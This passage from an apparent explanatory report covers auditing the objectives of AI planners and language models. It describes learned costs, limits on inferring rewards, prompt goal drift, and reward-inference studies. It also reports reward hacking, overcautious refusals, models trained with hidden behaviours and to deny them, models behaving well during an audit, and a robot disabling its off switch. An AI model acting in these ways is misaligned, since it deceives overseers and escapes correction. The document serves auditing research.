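An auditor of such a system could freeze the coefficients mid-flight and let the planner continue with them. If the drone still flies sensibly through several gates, the written cost contains much of the goal. If it fails almost immediately, the goal is in the network. The auditor then has to test the network as a policy, for example by moving one gate at a time and recording which coefficients change. The reward used in training is a better guide to the designers' intentions than any single cost the network outputs.

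### Goals in a learned space

Robots that plan from camera images usually have a very short cost formula. The robot arm in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) works towards a picture of the desired result. An encoder turns the picture into a grid of features, 360,448 numbers in all, and a world model predicts the features that would follow each action. The cost is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted numbers and the corresponding numbers for the picture. In tests on arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data, the system completed 80 per cent of attempts to pick up a cup and place it elsewhere, and 65 per cent with a box.

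Everything specific about this goal depends on the encoder. When the researchers plotted the cost for one reaching task, it was lowest for a move in the right direction but only about half the correct distance. In practice, replanning covered the remaining distance. The model also has to infer from the image which way the arm's axes point, so the researchers had to try several camera positions by hand to find one that worked well. Moving the camera can therefore change what the arm does even though the formula stays the same. For picking up and placing, the operator supplied three pictures, and the planner used them as goals in turn for four, ten and four steps. An auditor would need that schedule as well as the pictures.

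Distance in a learned space may bear little relation to distance in the world. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, studied LeWorldModel, a small world model that learns from images, on a simulated task in which an agent moves between two rooms through a door. The planner minimised the squared distance between the predicted features and those of the goal. It reached 94 per cent of goals that were 25 steps away but only 26 per cent of goals 100 steps away. Singh compared distances between the encoder's features with distances in the rooms:

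| True distance | Average distance between features |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.92 |
| 40–60 | 19.68 |
| 80–100 | 20.61 |
| 100–120 | 20.68 |
| 120–150 | 20.60 |
| 150–300 | 19.93 |

The cost hardly changes beyond about 80 units from the goal and falls beyond about 120, so moving away from the goal can lower it. In 26 of the 37 failures, the agent finished farther from the goal than it had started. Someone who read the formula would reasonably have said that the planner was trying to reach the goal.

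The encoder had kept the information, since a simple linear readout recovered the agent's position from the same features almost perfectly. Singh tried two other costs without changing the encoder or the world model. When the planner minimised the distance between positions recovered by the readout, success on distant goals rose from 26 to 88 per cent. When it used a small network's estimate of how many steps apart two images were, success rose to 98 per cent. The network predicted straight-line distance less well than the readout did, but its cost was 24 per cent higher for a goal on the other side of the wall, whereas the original cost was 4 per cent lower.

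These results come from one simple environment, with a single training run for each of the four models compared. Other groups have found similar results. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) reports that a small adapter on top of a different frozen encoder raised success from 54 to 98 per cent in one simulated task and from 82 to 96 per cent in another, over 50 trials of each.

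Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, explain how an encoder can record something accurately without its affecting the cost. Suppose the features are two numbers, ten times the brightness of the scene and a tenth of an object's position. Anyone can recover the position exactly by multiplying the second number by ten. But the squared distance between two scenes is

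100 × (difference in brightness)² + 0.01 × (difference in position)²

A planner that minimised this would leave the object up to 100 units out of place to avoid a 1-unit change in brightness. Hu and colleagues prove that a perfectly recoverable quantity can have arbitrarily little influence. On a cube-moving task, they found a correlation of 0.00 between LeWorldModel's distances and differences in the cube's actual state. For an encoder with pretrained visual features, the correlation was 0.46.

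This matters for auditing because a common way to study a neural network is to train a probe, a small model that predicts some quantity from the network's features. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the planner's choices depend on it. Hu and colleagues also tested this distinction during training. With one of the two solvers they tried, making distances match differences in the relevant state raised average success on all five tasks, by between 2.5 and 10.2 percentage points. Making that state easier to recover improved planning less consistently.

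They also prove a limit on how much worse the planner's choice can be than the best candidate. If the world model makes no errors, the excess in squared distance from the goal is at most 2s√(M(1 − ρ)), where M is the number of candidate plans, ρ is the correlation between the cost and the true squared distance, and s is the standard deviation of the true squared distances. The guarantee is weak for realistic searches. With 300 candidates and a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about 3.5 standard deviations, so an auditor would learn more by measuring the cost directly.

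The auditor would test the cost on pairs of situations whose real differences are known, to see whether it ranks them sensibly. The pairs should cover whatever the auditor worries about, such as a cup that is upright in one image and tipped over in another. Some pairs should use the world model's predictions instead of real images, because the planner scores predictions. When Singh applied a step-counting network to LeWorldModel's original released weights, the network's error was 74 per cent larger on predicted features than on real ones. Further training on predicted features reduced this gap, but planning with the network still reached only 34 per cent of distant goals, compared with 70 per cent for the cruder position readout.

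An ordinary distance is the same in both directions, even though breaking a glass is much easier than mending it. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) describes a learned cost that depends on direction, so it can represent such differences. If a planner uses an ordinary distance, an auditor who swapped the start and the goal would find that breaking the glass and mending it count as equally large steps.

### Plans the solver never tries

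A learned cost can have many local minima, as *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) points out, and then the choice of solver also affects behaviour. The robot arm in *V-JEPA 2* uses the cross-entropy method, which draws 800 random actions from a bell curve, keeps those with the lowest cost, fits a new bell curve to them and repeats this ten times. The planner considers one move at a time, of at most about 13 centimetres, and each decision takes 16 seconds. With a horizon of one move, it is unlikely to find a plan that makes the picture look worse before it looks better, such as reaching around an obstacle. The intermediate pictures are there partly to make up for this short horizon.

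Good plans are harder to find by chance when they are longer. Suppose a good plan requires each of three moves to fall within a particular tenth of its range. Only one random plan in 1,000 qualifies, so a batch of 512 will contain none about 60 per cent of the time. Later rounds concentrate on the best plans found so far, which may lead the search further away from the good one. TD-MPC2 uses batches of 512. It makes the search more efficient by taking 24 plans in each batch from a learned policy and by starting each search from its previous solution. However, the policy and the previous solution then influence which plans the cost function is used to compare.

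The drone experiments include an example of this. To descend as fast as possible, a drone has to turn upside down and push itself towards the ground. Romero and colleagues' conventional planner could not follow that manoeuvre, so it used almost no thrust and let the drone fall. The planner averaged 4.25 metres per second, against about 10 for the other two systems, but it completed 72 per cent of its runs, more than either of them. An observer might well have inferred that its cost put safety before speed, although its task was to follow the fastest possible path.

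Running the search again with more samples or from different starting points will reveal some of these failures. Hansen and colleagues' use of a learned policy suggests another test, in which the auditor adds the most worrying plan to the batch by hand and has the planner score it alongside its own. If the worrying plan has the lower cost, the system has avoided it only because the search did not find it, and a faster computer could change the system's behaviour without any change to the cost. The coffee-fetching robot, for example, would leave its off switch alone if its solver never tried disabling it, but this test would show that the plan to disable it has the lower cost.

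## Inferring the objectives of systems that have none written down

In a planner with an explicit objective, the objective and the solver are separate pieces of code, so an auditor can score a plan that the planner never tried. Someone who sees only a system's behaviour has to infer both, and can easily mistake a weak solver for an unusual objective. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that watching for longer does not solve this problem. They were writing about people, whose goals many researchers want AI systems to learn by observation, but the proof applies to any system that acts.

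### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a way of pursuing it

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by a reward and a decision rule that turns rewards into behaviour. The rule may be clever, foolish or biased. A reward and a rule fit if applying the rule to the reward produces the observed behaviour. Behaviour alone cannot rule out any goal, because every possible reward fits with a rule that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is.

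The one-step cart with equal weights always moves halfway to the mark. All of these accounts fit:

| Reward | Decision rule |
|---|---|
| −(x + u)² − u² | take the action with the highest reward |
| (x + u)² + u² | take the action with the lowest reward |
| 0 for everything | always move halfway |
| 1 for moving halfway, 0 for anything else | take the action with the highest reward |

The first row is the natural account. In the second, the cart's goal is to be far from the mark and to waste effort, but it always takes the worst possible action for that goal. A perfect maximiser of R and a perfect minimiser of −R act alike in every state and every environment, so no behavioural experiment can tell them apart. Amin and Singh's method of designing environments avoids this problem only by assuming that the agent always takes an optimal action. The choice matters to anyone who wants to help the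 agent, because an assistant that acted on the second account would push the cart away from the mark.

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A few extra lines turn a program for any account that fits into a program for the third or fourth row. The new program uses the old one to work out what the agent would do, then attaches a reward of zero or a reward for doing that. These degenerate accounts are therefore never much longer than the shortest account that fits. Reversing both the reward and the rule takes only two minus signs, and for the cart, the perverse second row is shorter to write than the first.

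They also conjecture that a sensible account of a person's goals and biases is much longer than the degenerate ones. Their case for this is less convincing. Human biases are complicated, but so is human behaviour, and the shortest program that produces the behaviour might work by using goals and biases. The sensible account would then be among the shortest, but an account with the opposite goal would explain the same behaviour and be almost as short.

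### What a known solver settles

An auditor can read a planner's decision rule. If the solver looks for the lowest cost, the auditor knows which outcomes rank higher, whether the programmer wrote "minimise the cost" or "maximise its negative". A candidate reward then fits only if applying this rule to it produces the observed behaviour. For the one-step cart with a quadratic cost of the usual form, only one ratio of weights fits.

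Shaped rewards still produce the same behaviour as the originals, and an error in the model can still look like a preference. A difference in beliefs can also hide opposite goals, as in a poker game that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Alice has a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would give Bob a better hand, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand and pays the winner. Her call makes sense if she wants the money and has judged from the cards that she will probably win. It also makes sense if she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and has judged from his confidence that he will.

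If Alice were a program, an auditor could check whether its code calculates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this works only if names in the code, such as "card estimate", mean what they seem to mean. The auditor can also test whether a name is accurate by changing Bob's behaviour while keeping the cards the same. A function that really estimates from the cards will still return the same number.

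### Assuming limits on rationality

Researchers who study people have no code to read, so they have to assume how people decide. Many assume that people choose the better option more often but make random mistakes. The strength of the preference they infer then depends on λ, the amount of randomness they assume. In the earlier example, where someone turns left three times as often as right, raising λ from 1 to 10 raises the inferred preference for left from 1.1 to 11. The choices alone therefore can't distinguish a weak preference from a strong one acted on more randomly. If λ were −1, the same choices would mean that the person prefers right but is systematically bad at choosing it. Researchers exclude this possibility by assuming, without evidence from the data, that λ is positive.

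Treating mistakes as random also misdescribes people who are consistently short-sighted or overconfident. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) sets out a general method for inferring such limits. The analyst chooses a family of decision rules with adjustable settings, fixes some settings as a standard of good behaviour, and infers the rest from the data. In the paper's main example, the agent maximises reward minus penalties for the complexity of its decisions and of the way it forms beliefs. The inferred settings can describe, for instance, how flexible a doctor's decisions are or how optimistic the doctor's beliefs seem to be.

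This approach can separate a biased belief from an unusual goal, but only within the family the analyst chose. Jarrett and colleagues state that the result depends on "conscious choices" about the decision rule and how to invert it. Another analyst who chose a different family could attribute the same treatment decisions to different goals. For a planner, an auditor can usually look up the corresponding limits, such as the horizon and the number of plans the solver tries.

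### Goals written in prompts

A language model produces text one piece at a time from its trained weights, and has neither a written objective function nor a separate solver. However, its operators often write a goal in the prompt it receives before it starts work. Anyone can read an instruction to maximise a fund's profits, for example, and it is good evidence of what the operators intended.

A prompt is not an objective in the sense that a planner's cost function is. The model receives the prompt as input, as a reactive network receives a camera image, and the trained weights determine its effect. A robot arm that plans towards a picture also receives its goal as input, but the picture goes into a distance formula, and the solver ranks every plan by that formula. A language model may compare plans in writing before it acts, but its design does not require it to carry out the plan that best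 achieves the goal in the prompt.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B language model on small grids. The prompt told it to reach a goal square, and it could see the whole grid. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key.

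In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 per cent, compared with 76 per cent when there was no key. A planner that minimised steps would treat the key like any other square, though its solver might break ties in favour of one path. The written goal did not include collecting keys for their own sake, so the model's tendency to pick up the key must have come from its training or from the way the prompt described keys and doors.

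The model may fail because it is bad at navigation rather than because it has a second goal. Arghal and colleagues found that it made more mistakes on larger grids with more walls, but not when they rotated or reflected a grid. They also trained probes on the model's internal activity and recovered rough maps of its position and the goal's. Its moves were broadly consistent with these maps. The probes help distinguish a model that has misread the grid from one that has read it correctly but heads elsewhere, though the model may not use everything a probe can recover.

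The effect of a written goal can also weaken over a long task. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift in language model agents, followed agents over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). All the agents drifted further from their instructions when the task was long, required them to adapt and pressured them to pursue something else.

More recent agents keep to their assigned goals better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents that had to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund held to that goal well under pressure. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued the drift instead of correcting it. A model's ability to prioritise one instruction over another poorly predicted whether it would resist this inherited drift.

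A planner that takes over from a badly tuned one would inherit only the situation the first planner left. If the first had driven the cart to 12 metres, the second would start there and optimise its own objective. A language model that takes over from another agent also receives the record of what that agent did, and can continue its pattern. An auditor therefore needs to test a written goal together with the kinds of history the agent will encounter, and to substitute a different goal to see how much of the behaviour changes.

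### The Alignment Auditor

Since prompts leave so much unspecified, some researchers have tried to infer what language models optimise from the text the models write. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained small and medium-sized models to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover this reward from the outputs alone, by comparing how each model continued the same prompts before and after training.

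Bou and colleagues' method turns each continuation into a list of numbers, or features, taken from the language model itself, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The larger the difference in reward between two continuations, the more likely the higher-scoring one came from the retrained model. The method starts with a bell curve for each weight and updates the curves over five rounds of data, rather than returning a single set of weights. Bou and colleagues track the curves' combined width using the logarithm of the product of their variances.

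For Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, they compared the full procedure with a single round:

| | Single round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the product of variances | −196 | −897 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| Chance of ranking a non-toxic text above a toxic one | 80% | 83% |

Bou and colleagues take the first row as evidence that the procedure removes most of the ambiguity about the reward. The fall looks enormous partly because the figure sums contributions from every feature. If the features have this model's usual width of 2,048 numbers, a fall of 701 means the variance of a typical weight shrank by about 29 per cent.

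The narrowing also follows from the method's mathematics. Suppose two continuations differ by d in some feature, and P is the estimated probability that the first came from the retrained model. At the method's optimum, this pair adds an amount proportional to d²P(1 − P) to the reciprocal of the weight's variance. That amount is never negative, so the curve can only become narrower, whether or not the true reward is a weighted sum of these features. The amount is largest when P is a half, and P would tend to stay there if the pairs were labelled at random, so random labels could narrow the curves at least as quickly as good ones.

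A narrow distribution rules out other weights within the assumed family, but gives no evidence against rewards outside it. The method ranked nearly a quarter of pairs in the wrong order, possibly because the two models' outputs overlap or because no weighted sum can represent the reward. An auditor could shuffle the labels and repeat the analysis. The curves would still narrow, but accuracy on new pairs should fall to about 50 per cent, so accuracy is better evidence that the method has found a real pattern.

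The width of the distribution is more useful as a warning about unfamiliar text. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, the variance of the inferred reward ranked an affected output above an unaffected one about 87 per cent of the time, while the toxicity classifier's score did little better than chance. The researchers also report a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and a text's distance from the training data. Much of that correlation follows from the formula, because the variance of a weighted sum grows with the square of the features. An auditor can use the variance to see where not to trust the inferred reward, but not to identify the model's goal.

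As a final check, Bou and colleagues retrained the original model using the reward at the centre of the inferred distribution. With the reward inferred after only one round of data, the model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". This is reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. With the rewards inferred in later rounds, the text was fluent and toxicity fell about as much as it had under the true reward.

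The method also worked on a helpfulness task, ordering 72.5 per cent of pairs correctly for the one-billion-parameter model and 72.9 per cent for a model eight times larger. The researchers acknowledge that a weighted sum of fixed features is restrictive and that weak features could hide what matters.

### IR³

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network of 98 million parameters. They showed it one response from a retrained model and four from the original, and trained it to pick out the retrained model's response. This works because of how developers usually train language models on human preferences. They reward good responses but penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. With the strength of that penalty set to 1, the ideal result satisfies

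reward = log(new probability of the response ÷ old probability) + a constant for each prompt.

Suppose the original model gave answer A 20 per cent of the time and answer B 80 per cent, and the retrained model gives A 60 per cent and B 40 per cent. A has become three times as likely and B half as likely, so the reward for A is higher than the reward for B by log 6, or about 1.8. The constants are unknown, so the method can compare two answers to the same question but not answers to different questions.

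With five different reward models as the known truth, the rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. Beigi and colleagues also trained new models on the inferred rewards and compared them with the models they had studied:

| Model | Average true reward | Win rate against the model under study |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Trained to imitate the outputs | 3.78 | 38.5% |
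| Trained on the inferred reward | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| Trained directly on the comparisons | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Model under study | 4.55 | 50.0% |

Direct preference optimisation, which trains directly on the comparisons, reproduced the behaviour best but produced no separate reward that anyone could inspect. Beigi and colleagues accept this result because they wanted a reward they could break down into parts. To get one, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses another network's internal activity as a small number of active features. Each feature adds or subtracts a definite amount from the reward, so an auditor can see how much each one contributed to any response's score.

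They then looked for features that contributed unusually heavily to the reward of known reward-hacking responses. For a model that had learned to write too much, they found 22 such features, which another language model helped to label as elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. For an overcautious model, they found 19, including stock refusals and hedging. The total contribution of these features was higher for a hacked response than for a normal one 86 to 91 per cent of the time. Simple rules, such as checking the length, ranked the hacked response higher 58 to 79 per cent of the time.

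Penalising the suspect features in further training reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent. Refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8 to 91.2 per cent. This is good evidence that the features were connected to the unwanted behaviour. The finding would be useful to a developer even if the inferred reward were wrong in other ways.

The method needs perhaps 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hacking it is meant to detect, which is an important limit for auditing. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it less applicable to kinds of hacking that nobody has anticipated. The features also belong to the network that the auditors trained, so a feature labelled "caveats" helps explain how that network scores text, but the language model may contain nothing that corresponds to it.

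### Why matching behaviour is not enough

The formula behind *IR³* gives a reward for almost any two language models, provided that each can produce whatever the other can. Even if someone had altered the second model's weights at random, the logarithm of the change in probabilities would be a reward that explains the alteration perfectly. Like the fourth row in the cart's table, it would reward the system for doing whatever it does. In both sets of experiments, the researchers knew that a reward had shaped the retrained model because they had supplied it. An auditor who doesn't know whether a reward shaped a model can't infer from a good fit that one did.

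Both methods also infer only what training changed, not everything the model tends to pursue. If the original and retrained models flatter users equally, comparing them will not reveal the flattery.

Retraining a model on the inferred reward is a more demanding test than checking the fit, because it can expose a reward that fails when a model is trained on it, as the fragments from the first round did. Success shows only that the inferred reward and the training method together produce similar behaviour on the prompts tested. Suppose one reward penalises threats and another penalises a list of violent words. If every threat in the test contains a listed word, and those words appear only in threats, training on either reward could produce the same outputs. A polite threat containing none of the listed words would distinguish the two rewards. An auditor should therefore look for prompts on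 which the rival rewards disagree, just as changing a planner's discount can expose a shaped reward.

Arghal and colleagues doubt that experiments of this kind could determine a language model's goal in general, because the theory assumes that a system perfectly maximises a constant goal, which a language model is unlikely to do. A model with a harmful goal might also behave well during an audit because doing so serves that goal.

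One way to measure how well audits work is to test them on models with known hidden behaviours. In *AuditBench*, Conmy, Bowman and colleagues (2026) released 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and to deny it when asked. An automated investigator did best when it used other models to generate varied prompts. Its success depended heavily on how the audited models had been trained. Models that had learned the behaviour from invented documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations, and more training against confessing made auditing harder.

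Even people who deliberately train a behaviour into a model can be wrong about the result, so their training records may not reliably describe what the model does. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 such models before testing an auditing method that fine-tunes a limited number of a model's parameters. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed, and the method worked on all seven.
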